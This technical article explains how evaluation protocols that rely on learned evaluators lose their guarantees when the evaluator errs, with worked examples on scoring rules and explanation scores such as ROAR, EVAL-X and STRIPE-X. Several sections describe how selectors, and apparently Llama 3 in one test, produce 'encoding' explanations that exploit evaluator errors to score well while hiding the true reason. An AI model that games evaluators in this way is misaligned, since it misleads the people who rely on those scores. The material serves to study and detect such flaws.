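# When an imperfect evaluator breaks the guarantees of an evaluation protocol

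## Protocols that rely on a learned evaluator

An evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for scoring, paying for or choosing between things whose quality nobody can measure directly, such as explanations of a prediction, product reviews, or a language model's answers to hard questions. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have designed many such protocols and proved theorems about them, often by assuming that one component returns correct probabilities or verdicts. In practice that component is a model trained on finite data or a fallible human or AI judge, so the theorem applies to a slightly different system from the one in use.

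A protocol that relies on a learned evaluator has three parts. The rule sets what participants may submit and how submissions become scores, payments or a decision. The evaluator is the learned predictor or judge whose outputs the rule treats as correct. The theorem guarantees the right result if the evaluator is exact, meaning that its stated probabilities equal the true ones.

Suppose a town pays a forecaster for a daily probability of rain. The town has no rain gauge, so an image classifier, which is the evaluator here, decides from camera pictures whether it rained. The forecaster's pay depends on the probability she gave to the classifier's output. With a suitable payment formula, one can prove that she maximises her expected pay by stating her real belief, provided the classifier is always right. The proof assumes this accuracy, so a broken camera doesn't make the proof invalid, but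 the guarantee no longer applies.

Some theorems need no such premise. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and honest bidding is optimal whatever the seller believes about the bidders. A seller with poor estimates may set a poor reserve price and lose revenue, but the bids stay honest. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this case with general payment schemes, for which even work that aims only at honesty often assumes accurate knowledge of how participants' private information is correlated. The complaint that designers assume too much knowledge is called Wilson's critique, after the economist Robert Wilson, who raised it in 1985.

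Protocols with an evaluator inside them turn up in several fields:

- EVAL-X, a method that Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, analyse, scores an explanation by how well the inputs it selects predict the label.
- Feature-importance tests check whether an input carries information about an outcome beyond the other inputs, using an estimate of how the inputs vary together.
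- Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed, pays a reviewer according to how well her report predicts another reviewer's.
- In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI system breaks a claim into subclaims, a second puts probabilities on them, and human judgment settles the final step.
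- Developers measure a model's accuracy by having a judge mark its answers right or wrong.
- Best-of-n selection draws many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, sometimes from an ensemble of several evaluators.
- Recalibration adjusts an evaluator's probabilities to fit a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that developers hold back from training.
- Conformal methods use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level.

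### Conditional probability, the log score and KL divergence

A conditional probability is the chance of an event among the cases that share some known feature. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of the days when the barometer is falling, so the probability of rain given a falling barometer is 0.7. Suppose also that half of these days have westerly winds, with a 0.9 chance of rain, and half have easterly winds, with a 0.5 chance. All three numbers are correct conditional probabilities, and they differ only in what the forecaster knows. "Exact" therefore means exact for a stated set of inputs. If a theorem requires the probability given both barometer and wind, a model given only the barometer reading produces the wrong number on every day when the barometer is falling.

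To compare forecasts one needs a score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, in units called nats, and higher is better. It is never positive. A forecast of 0.9 scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if it rains and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if it stays dry. When the true chance is 0.7, the average scores are

- forecast 0.7: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611
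- forecast 0.9: 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.765

The overconfident forecast loses 0.154 nats per day on average. This loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. If outcome *i* has true probability qᵢ and the forecast gives it pᵢ, the divergence is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all outcomes. It is zero when the forecast matches the true distribution and positive otherwise.

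A score with this property, where the truth is the unique best forecast on average, is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, review the theory and show how easily a plausible score fails the test. One of their examples simply pays the forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome. In the rain case a forecast of 0.7 would then earn 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1 would earn 0.7, so she should exaggerate. (Papers differ on the sign. Many recent ones, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treat the score as a loss to minimise.)

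A small error in a probability can lower the log score very little or a great deal, depending on how close the probability is to zero. A forecast of 0.71 when the true probability is 0.7 loses about 0.0002 nats on average. Lowering a forecast from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes it by less than one percentage point, but if the event happens, the score drops by 4.6 nats. A forecast of exactly zero for an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

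Developers can measure an evaluator's average log score on labelled cases, but they cannot measure its KL divergence from the truth this way. The average score depends on both the divergence and the randomness that even an exact evaluator would face, and nobody knows how large that randomness is. A score of −0.611 might come from an exact forecast of an unpredictable event or from a mediocre forecast of a more predictable one.

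### Calibration

Labelled cases can show whether an evaluator is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p. An exact evaluator is always calibrated, but the converse is false. For example, a model that outputs 0.7 on every falling-barometer day is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of those days, even if its output is off by 0.2 each day from the chance of rain given both barometer and wind.

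Under the log score, the constant forecast averages −0.611, and a forecaster who also used the wind would average −0.509, so the constant forecast, though calibrated, scores 0.102 nats a day lower. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes the standard way to split such a loss into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the divergence between the stated probability and the actual frequency among cases with the same forecast. Refinement loss is the remainder, and it grows when a model gives the same probability to cases that really differ. For the constant forecast, calibration loss is zero and refinement loss is the whole 0.611. Gneiting and Raftery similarly note that forecasts taken from the long-run historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability too widely to be of much use.

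Whether calibration is enough depends on how the protocol uses the evaluator's scores. If the protocol accepts only answers that score at least 0.95, calibration ensures that at most 5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. But calibration may not be enough for a protocol that has to decide which of two particular days was more likely to bring rain, because a calibrated evaluator can output 0.7 for both.

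### Where misestimation comes from

Misestimation is any gap between the evaluator's probabilities and the true ones. It has three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Finite-sample error shrinks as training data grow. An estimate of the chance of rain when the barometer is falling, made by counting wet days, will typically be off by about 0.046 after 100 days and about 0.005 after 10,000. Gneiting and Raftery show more generally that when a model is fitted by maximising its average score under a strictly proper rule, the fitted parameter approaches the true one as the sample grows. This holds only if the model has a true parameter.

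A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. For example, a model with no input for wind cannot express a probability that is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the wind. Even with unlimited data it will predict 0.7, because maximising the log score selects the available distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence, and an average divergence of 0.102 nats will remain. Theorems about learned evaluators tend to exclude both misspecification and finite-sample error with a brief assumption. Puli and colleagues assume that one of the models in their scoring method is "flexible enough", which rules out misspecification, and that it reaches the "population maximum" of its training objective, which rules out finite-sample error.

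The remaining source of misestimation is use on cases unlike the training data. Suppose the model does receive wind direction as an input, and developers fit it almost perfectly to records from a coast where westerlies bring rain. Inland, behind a mountain range, easterlies may bring the rain instead. Adding more coastal records will only reinforce the coastal pattern, and the model will score very well on coastal days held back for testing. Puli and colleagues list reliance on shortcut features among the causes of misestimation in their setting. These features predict the label for reasons that need not carry over to new cases.

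Evaluation protocols are especially exposed to this last source because participants influence what the evaluator sees. For example, an explanation method determines which inputs to hide, and a debater decides how to break up a claim. Anyone whose pay or training reward depends on the evaluator's output has a reason to look for unusual cases where that output is too favorable. The average error on ordinary test cases is weak evidence about the error in those cases.

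### Four kinds of guarantee

The theorems also differ in what they promise.

**A top-score guarantee** means that any candidate that gets the highest possible score is good. It does not cover candidates with lower scores. Suppose a good candidate scores 10, a bad one 8 and another good one 6. The guarantee holds, but someone who cannot use the top candidate, perhaps because it is too long or too costly, will pick the bad one next.

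A **ranking guarantee** closes that gap by ensuring that every good candidate outranks every bad one. Puli and colleagues define both properties for explanations and call them weak and strong detection.

**An honesty guarantee** means that a person or AI system choosing what to report gets the highest expected reward by reporting truthfully. When several participants report at once, the guarantee is usually that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest if the others are honest. There may also be other equilibria in which nobody is honest.

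An **error-rate guarantee** limits how often a procedure goes wrong, say to 5 per cent of cases. The limit applies to the overall rate, so it can hold even when the procedure fails badly on some identifiable group of cases and does very well on the rest.

### Why margins matter

In the town with the camera, suppose that the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry days, and that the forecaster knows this. She believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The chance that the classifier outputs "rain" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so 0.66 is now her best report, because her pay depends on the classifier's output. With an error rate *e*, her best report is 0.7 − 0.4*e*. The honesty guarantee fails at any error rate above zero, because even with a perfect classifier, reports close to her real belief would earn her almost as much as reporting that belief.

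Now suppose the town accepts only the reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and her belief is always one of these. If she believes 0.7, she does best to report it until the classifier's error rate reaches about 24 per cent, when 0.5 becomes better. If she believes 0.9, she switches to 0.7 once the error rate passes about 11 per cent. She therefore reports all three beliefs honestly at any error rate up to about 11 per cent, but the town gets coarser forecasts. Paying more per nat would not have produced this robustness, since a larger payment multiplies the reward for honesty and the distortion by the same factor.

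An imperfect evaluator still ranks two candidates correctly if the gap between their true scores is more than twice the largest error in either estimate. For example, suppose a good candidate has a true score of −0.50 and a bad one has −0.56. If each estimate is within 0.02 of the true score, the good candidate still ranks higher, with −0.52 against −0.54 at worst. If the estimates can be off by 0.04, the order can reverse.

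A theorem may guarantee that good candidates score strictly higher than bad ones without guaranteeing a gap of any particular size, and among many candidates, a bad one may score arbitrarily close to the best. The condition also requires a bound on the largest error among the candidates being compared, and a bound on the average error is not enough. If the average error over 1,000 candidates is 0.001 nats, a single candidate's score could still be wrong by a full nat, and a rule that picks the highest score is likely to select that candidate if the error raises its score.

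An error-rate guarantee can tolerate some evaluator mistakes if the procedure's actual error rate is below the guaranteed maximum. If the maximum is 10 per cent and the actual rate is 7 per cent, the evaluator's mistakes can raise the rate by up to three percentage points without breaking the guarantee. If the actual rate is already 10 per cent, any increase breaks it.

Designers can sometimes build in a margin for error. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings compute payments that keep honest reviewing optimal for every prior belief within a set distance of the one the designer assumed. In other protocols, the margin has to come from the problem itself. The debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that an honest debater can win only if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion, so a correct argument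 without this stability can lose.

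## Scoring explanations with a model trained on masked inputs

Many methods explain a prediction by selecting a subset of the inputs, such as a few patches of a chest X-ray or a few words of a film review. The mask specifies which inputs are shown and which are hidden, and it can differ from case to case. Such an explanation consists of the mask and the values of the visible inputs.

Nobody has a known correct answer to check such explanations against. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call it a paradox that people want explanations because they lack precise knowledge of how the model behaves, yet need that knowledge to judge the explanations. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. If the selected inputs are the ones that matter, it should be possible to predict the label well from them and badly from the rest.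 The label can be a real outcome, such as a diagnosis, or the output of the model being explained.

This test needs a predictor that works on incomplete inputs, called the evaluator. ROAR, FRESH and EVAL-X differ mainly in how they train it. We assume for now that training is always perfect, so the evaluator is exact for the data it learned from.

### Retraining on altered inputs: ROAR and FRESH

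The test that takes the least compute deletes the selected inputs, runs the original model on what remains and records how far its accuracy falls. But the model was not trained on inputs with parts deleted, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the altered photographs, reached 63.53 per cent, so lost information explained only a small part of the original drop and unfamiliar inputs explained the rest.

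Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and use the explanation method to rank the inputs of every training and test case by importance.
2. In each case, replace the top-ranked fraction (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent) with an uninformative constant.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training cases.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test cases. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method scores.

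By this measure several popular methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH for text classification. One model scores the importance of each word, an extractor uses the scores to pick a short snippet, and a separate classifier learns to predict the label from the snippets alone. If the classifier predicts well, the snippets contain enough information to identify the label. Puli and colleagues instead describe FRESH as predicting the label from the inputs that the explanation leaves out. They prove a negative result about their version, and the example below extends it to the original.

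### How a mask can carry the label

A retrained classifier can learn from which values are masked as well as from the visible values. Suppose an explanation method uses all of a patient's data to select height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither feature is evidence of either illness, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which feature was selected.

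Explanation methods can learn such codes without anyone intending it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined L2X, which trains a selector to choose inputs together with a predictor to guess the label from them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy while selecting a single pixel per image. The value of one pixel cannot identify a digit, but the selector could choose any of the 784 positions in a 28 by 28 image, and training had turned that choice into a code for the label.

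Puli and colleagues call such explanations encoding. Let *v* be a set of inputs, x_v the values of those inputs, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly *v* and 0 otherwise. They define a method as encoding if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the label *y* and E_v are dependent given x_v. This means that someone who already knows the visible values can predict the label better by learning that the method chose those inputs.

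Encoding requires that the visible values leave some doubt about whether the method would choose this subset, and that resolving this doubt helps to predict the label. A method that always selects the same inputs fails the first condition, and one that picks inputs by tossing a coin fails the second because the toss is unrelated to the label.

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* = 1, the label copies *a* with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. If *c* = 0, it copies *b* in the same way. An explanation method shows only *a* when *c* = 1 and only *b* when *c* = 0. Given only that *a* = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if *c* = 1) and 0.5 (if *c* = 0). But the method shows *a* only when *c* = 1, so when it shows *a* = 1, the probability is 0.9. The method is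 encoding because *c* affects both the label and the mask but is never shown.

Jethani and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin level, which is the reason the scan mattered.

ROAR and FRESH both give the three-bit method their best possible score. When *c* = 1, ROAR deletes *a* and leaves *b* and *c*, which carry no information about the label. The case *c* = 0 is symmetrical. The retrained classifier can only guess, with an average log score of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the deletion looks perfect. In the original FRESH, the classifier receives the one visible bit and learns that the label matches it 90 per cent of the time. Its average log score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 =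 −0.33, as good as that of an exact predictor with all three bits. Both classifiers are already exact for their own training data, so better training would not fix the problem, which is that the explanation method produced that data.

### EVAL-X: one model for all masks

Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, a single model trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature stays visible with probability one half, whatever its value, so the mask carries no information about the label for the model to learn. The model's training score is highest when it outputs the true probability of the label given the visible values, for every possible subset of features.

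To score an explanation method, one masks each test case as the method directs and averages the log probability that the model gives to the actual label:

EVAL-X = average of ln q(y | x_v), where *v* is the subset selected for that case.

Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0 to 11.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. The accuracy of INVASE, which also trains its selector and predictor together, fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, whose selector learns against a predictor trained on random masks. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent.

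In the three-bit example, an exact EVAL-X model gives probability 0.7 to the label that matches the visible bit and 0.3 to the other. The encoding explanation therefore scores 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. Other selections compare as follows:

| Selection | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, plus *a* if *c* = 1 or *b* if *c* = 0 | no | −0.33 |
| *a* if *c* = 1, *b* if *c* = 0 | yes | −0.44 |
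| always *a* | no | −0.61 |
| always *c* | no | −0.69 |

The top row is the optimum. The encoding explanation falls 0.12 nats short of it, which is the KL divergence between a true probability of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.7.

### Weak and strong detection

In this setting, the top-score guarantee is called weak detection, and it requires every top-scoring explanation to be non-encoding. The ranking guarantee is called strong detection, and it requires every non-encoding explanation to score higher than every encoding one. ROAR and FRESH lack even weak detection, since an encoding explanation ties for the top score under both.

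An exact EVAL-X has the weak property. Puli and colleagues show that an explanation's score falls short of the best possible score by the average KL divergence between two predictions of the label, one from all the inputs and one from the visible values. If an explanation has the best possible score, this divergence is zero, so the visible values predict the label as well as the full input does. The method's choice of subset depends only on the full input, so knowing which subset it chose cannot improve the prediction, and the explanation is non-encoding.

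This argument doesn't apply to scores below the maximum, and in the table the encoding explanation scores higher than two non-encoding ones. If users want short explanations and limit them to one input, no explanation can reach −0.33, and the best available score is the encoding explanation's −0.44. A search for the highest EVAL-X score will then select the encoding explanation.

When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to selecting a single input, its selections matched the encoding pattern in at least 80 per cent of cases in a simulation similar to the three-bit example. On an image task with a limit of one patch, they matched it in every case. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead let REAL-X choose how many inputs to select, with a small penalty for each, on data where one input determines which of two formulas gives the label. REAL-X selected that input every time. These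 results are consistent because only the *Hide&Seek* setting allows selections large enough to approach the optimum.

On the same data, INVASE selected the switch only about 51 per cent of the time. It sets hidden inputs to zero, and Ellinson and colleagues prove that a jointly trained selector and predictor can then hide the switch in at least half the cases without losing accuracy, because the zero encodes one of the switch's two settings. Their method replaces hidden inputs with random draws from the data, which makes it much harder for the predictor to tell which inputs are hidden. It had a median success rate of 100 per cent.

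### STRIPE-X and its proof

To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues add a penalty for encoding. The penalty uses mutual information, the average gain in log score, when predicting one variable, from learning another. It is zero if the two are independent. Their ENCODE-METER is the mutual information between the label and the indicator E_v given the visible values, averaged over the explanations that the method produces. It is zero exactly when the method is non-encoding. The full score, STRIPE-X, is

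STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER,

where α is a positive weight that the user sets.

In the three-bit example, when *a* = 1 is visible, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Learning whether the method would choose *a* changes this to 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. This adds 0.102 nats of information about the label on average, so the encoding explanation's STRIPE-X score is −0.44 − 0.102α. The score drops below the −0.69 of "always *c*" once α exceeds about 2.5, and at α = 20 it is −2.48.

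The proof compares every score with one threshold. Let H(y) be the entropy of the label, which is the negative of the average log score of an exact forecaster with no inputs. For a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, H(y) is 0.69.

1. For a non-encoding explanation, the EVAL-X model's probabilities are correct even for someone who also knows the mask. Correct probabilities based on some information score at least as well on average as correct probabilities based on none. The EVAL-X score is therefore at least −H(y), and with a penalty of zero the STRIPE-X score is too.
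2. No explanation can have a higher EVAL-X score than an exact predictor with all the inputs. That predictor's score exceeds −H(y) by the mutual information between the label and the inputs, I(y; x), which is 0.37 in the example.
3. An encoding explanation has some positive ENCODE-METER value, φ. If α is larger than I(y; x)/φ, the penalty is larger than I(y; x), and the STRIPE-X score falls below −H(y).

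In the example this argument asks for an α above 3.6, although 2.5 is already enough.

The required α depends on φ, and therefore on the explanation. By the theorem, for any pair of an encoding explanation and a non-encoding one, some sufficiently large α ranks them correctly. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many ways to assign masks to them, and one α can work for all of them. With continuous inputs, φ can be arbitrarily small, so no single α is enough.

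Suppose the example has a fourth input, a random number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the label. When the number is below 0.1, the method shows *a* or *b* according to *c*, as before. Otherwise it shows *c*. The method therefore encodes on only a tenth of the cases. Its EVAL-X score is −0.668 and its ENCODE-METER value is about 0.0006. At α = 20 its STRIPE-X score is −0.680, higher than the −0.693 of the non-encoding "always *c*". Raising α to 42 reverses the order, but if the method encodes on only one case in a hundred, α must exceed 400. A large α also multiplies any error in an estimated ENCODE-METER.

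Part of the proof holds for every α and shows that a non-encoding explanation never scores below −H(y). With exact models, a score below that threshold therefore proves encoding, but an explanation that scores above it may or may not be encoding.

### Dogs, cats and Llama 3

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on composite images made of four patches. The two on the left show a colour and the two on the right each show a dog or a cat. The upper animal determines the label if the colour is blue, and the lower animal does if it is red. They compared two non-encoding explanations with three encoding ones. Higher is better in every column, and the ROAR column gives the retrained model's log score with its sign reversed.

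| Explanation | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal: colour and the animal it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed: always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position: one of two colour patches, depending on the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction: the patch whose prediction best matches that of the full image | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
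| Marginal: the animal the colour points to, without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR puts two encoding explanations level with the optimal one. EVAL-X places the optimal explanation first but ranks the same two above the fixed one. STRIPE-X separates the groups, with both non-encoding explanations above −0.69 and all three encoding ones below. The weight was 20 in every experiment. The theory does not supply that number, and Puli and colleagues justify it by the fact that it separated explanations whose status they already knew. (The optimal explanation's penalty of 0.04 would be zero with exact models.)

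Their other test, from 2024, used explanations written by Llama 3, a language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The closing sentence works like *c* in the three-bit example, because it determines which adjective describes the movie. The prompt asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and as few words as possible to explain it, but also told it to include every word it had looked at.

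On the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, the explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497. This was above the threshold of −0.69, so EVAL-X did not indicate a problem. The ENCODE-METER value was 0.114, so with α = 20 the STRIPE-X score was −0.497 − 2.28 = −2.78, far below the threshold. Inspection showed that on more than 70 per cent of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the closing sentence that identified it, which is consistent with the low STRIPE-X score.

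The finding is clear for this task, but the task is artificial and the prompt's instructions conflicted, since asking for as few words as possible encourages a model to drop the closing sentence. The model tested was also from 2024, and later models may well follow the instruction better.

### Newer findings on retraining-based scores

Cai and colleagues found that leakage through the mask can also make ROAR score explanations too low. Suppose 70 pictures of tigers and 30 pictures of cats contain stripes. Stripes are evidence for "tiger" and against "cat", so an explanation method gives them a high score in the tiger pictures and a negative score in the cat pictures. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring inputs, which removes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Every picture that still has stripes then shows a cat. The retrained classifier learns this, so its accuracy stays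 high and ROAR gives the explanation a poor score even though it identified the stripes correctly.

They propose keeping the top-ranked inputs, deleting the rest, and retraining the model or, to save computation, fine-tuning it. In their small-scale tests, all three methods scored worse than random under ROAR with 90 per cent of the inputs removed. Under the new scores, Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first, as they had expected on theoretical grounds. This agreement is the main evidence for the new scores, and its strength depends on whether that expectation was correct. Keeping the top-ranked inputs doesn't prevent encoding either. In the three-bit example, a model retrained on the kept bit reaches −0.33 with the encoding explanation, just as in the original FRESH.

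A separate problem concerns the shape of the deleted region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which appeared at a workshop in 2026, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps of existing methods without using the image or the model. Blurring cannot add information about how the model works, but Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another smoothing filter improved it in 74, though many of the differences were small. A test on bird photographs suggests why. With half of each picture erased, retrained accuracy was 71 per cent when the gaps were scattered at random and 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so a solid block destroys information that scattered gaps leave behind. ROAR measures how much information about the label a deletion destroys, which can differ from how much the model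 relied on the deleted inputs.

Several researchers have moved to random masks, as in EVAL-X. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the model on masks that don't depend on any explanation, because retraining on an explanation's own masks leaks information. They then compared explanation methods with deliberately degraded versions, and their score recovered the known order better than earlier scores did. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports steadier results from masked fine-tuning than from a variant of ROAR, and suggests that the difference is probably due to leakage of the correct label. Random masks stop the evaluator from learning a code, but they don't by themselves ensure that encoding explanations score below all the others, as EVAL-X's failure at strong detection shows.

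### Explanations in free text

A written rationale can leak the label more directly than a mask can. *REV* (2022) points out that an evaluator can predict the label perfectly from a rationale that merely restates it, even though such a rationale justifies nothing, so accuracy cannot distinguish it from an informative one. *RORA* (2024) finds the same weakness in a score based on information gain. To address it, *RORA* identifies the parts of a rationale that leak the label and makes the evaluator unlearn them.

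The same issue has returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Researchers now test this reasoning by giving its opening part to another model and measuring how much it helps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) removes the credit whenever the opening part already contains the answer. It detects these leaks with text patterns for mathematics problems and with a small language model for science and law-school questions. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the first segment that states the complete correct answer. For two of its datasets, it does this with a language model instructed not to solve the problem or combine partial statements.

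These rules make leak detection more reliable, but they cover only explicit statements. Suppose the reasoning on a multiple-choice question discusses option C at length, ignores the others and never names an answer. A second model could guess C from the choice of topic alone, and neither detector would flag a leak. This is close to what Puli and colleagues call encoding, though they leave the extension to free text for future work. Their definition separates the visible values from the fact that the method chose to show them, and it is unclear where to draw that line in a written rationale.

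## How estimation error rewards a bad explanation

The guarantee that a top EVAL-X score rules out encoding assumes an exact evaluator. Puli and colleagues give a counterexample in which the evaluator is wrong about two masks. Their example has four inputs. Two are bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The other two, noise A and noise B, are random numbers unrelated to the label.

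When only noise A is visible, the evaluator gives probability 1 to the label 1, whatever the number is. When only noise B is visible, it gives probability 1 to the label 0. The correct probability is 0.5 in both cases. An explanation method could compute the XOR, then show noise A if the answer is 1 and noise B if it is 0. The evaluator's prediction would be right every time, so the explanation would score ln 1 = 0, the highest possible score. An exact evaluator would give it ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same score as random guessing.

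A good explanation, which shows both bits, also scores 0 if the evaluator is exact for that mask. The two explanations then tie for first place, and weak detection fails. A very small error on that mask is enough to rank the noise explanation first. For example, if the evaluator assigns the correct label probability 0.98 given both bits, the good explanation drops to −0.02. If users limit explanations to one input, no non-encoding explanation can score above −0.69, because neither bit alone carries any information about the XOR.

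A method that trains its selector to raise the evaluator's score, as REAL-X does, in effect searches for errors like those in this example, which suit the bad explanation perfectly. The example is therefore less contrived than it may look. For a binary label, the method needs only one mask on which the evaluator wrongly favors 1 and another on which it wrongly favors 0.

### Which explanations gain from error

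Let q(y | x_v) be the true probability of the label given the visible values, and p(y | x_v) the evaluator's estimate. The estimated score of an explanation splits into two parts:

average of ln p(y | x_v) = average of ln q(y | x_v) + average of ln [p(y | x_v) / q(y | x_v)].

The first part is the score an exact evaluator would give, and the second is the effect of the error. Both parts are averages over the explanation's selections, so each mask counts only in the cases where the method chose it.

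For a non-encoding explanation, the labels in those cases follow q, because knowing that the method chose the mask tells us nothing more about the label than the visible values do. The second part is then minus the KL divergence between q and p, so it is never positive, and error cannot raise the explanation's score.

For an encoding explanation, the labels follow a different distribution, r(y | x_v), which is the probability of the label given the visible values and the fact that the method chose to show them. The second part becomes

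KL(r ‖ q) − KL(r ‖ p),

averaged over the selections. It is positive whenever the evaluator's estimate is closer to r than the truth q is. The largest possible gain is KL(r ‖ q), which the explanation gets when p equals r. In the XOR example, r gives probability 1 to the actual label and q gives it 0.5, so the gain is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, exactly enough to lift the score from −0.69 to 0.

Ordinary overconfidence can have the same effect. In the three-bit example of the previous section, the label matches the bit that the encoding explanation shows 90 per cent of the time, but an exact evaluator gives the matching label a probability of only 0.7. The scores depend as follows on what the evaluator outputs for the matching label:

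| Evaluator's probability | Encoding explanation | Always *a* (non-encoding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 (exact) | −0.44 | −0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.76 |

An underconfident evaluator lowers both scores. An overconfident one raises the encoding explanation's score and lowers the other's, and at 0.9 the encoding explanation reaches the best possible score of −0.33. At that point the evaluator makes the same predictions as the FRESH classifier, which learned them from the method's own masks. Random masking prevents an evaluator from learning the code, but the evaluator can still produce the same predictions through ordinary error.

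If the method chooses its mask from the inputs alone, without seeing the label, estimation error can raise a bad explanation's average score to the true optimum but never above it. The evaluator's output is then a forecast based on those inputs, and no such forecast beats the exact one on average. A bad explanation can still outscore the optimal one in practice, because the evaluator is seldom exact for the optimal explanation either, and any error there lowers that explanation's score.

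### Why validation misses the error

The usual check on held-out data may miss an evaluator that is overconfident because it has fit noise. Puli and colleagues suggest choosing between candidate evaluators by their average log score on a validation set, over random subsets of the inputs (masks). That average covers every mask, but a bad explanation may rely on only two of them.

Suppose the evaluator in the XOR example outputs 0.99 and 0.01 on the two noise masks instead of 1 and 0, and is exact on all the others. On each of the two bad masks it loses

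0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats,

which is a very large error. The random masking that Jethani and colleagues use makes all masks equally likely. With four inputs there are 16 masks, and the average loss is 2/16 × 1.61 = 0.20 nats, which a developer would probably notice. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 masks, and the average loss falls to about 0.000003 nats. The bad explanation still scores ln 0.99 = −0.01 when it should score −0.69.

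No realistic validation set can detect a loss of 0.000003 nats. With 10,000 cases and one random mask each, the average log score in this example varies by about 0.003 nats from sample to sample, a thousand times the loss. There is only about a 2 per cent chance that either bad mask appears in the 10,000 draws.

Real explanations make the mismatch worse because users want them short. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which reviews methods that test a model by hiding inputs, points out that when there are many inputs, uniform sampling nearly always selects about half of them. The handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so a random mask shows 392 on average, and almost every mask shows between 350 and 434. The chance of a mask that shows a single pixel is about 1 in 10²³³. EVAL-X had therefore never trained on such a mask when it scored L2X's single-pixel explanations. The resulting accuracy of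 11.4 per cent was close to the right answer, but EVAL-X was extrapolating, and nothing in its training ensured that the result would be accurate.

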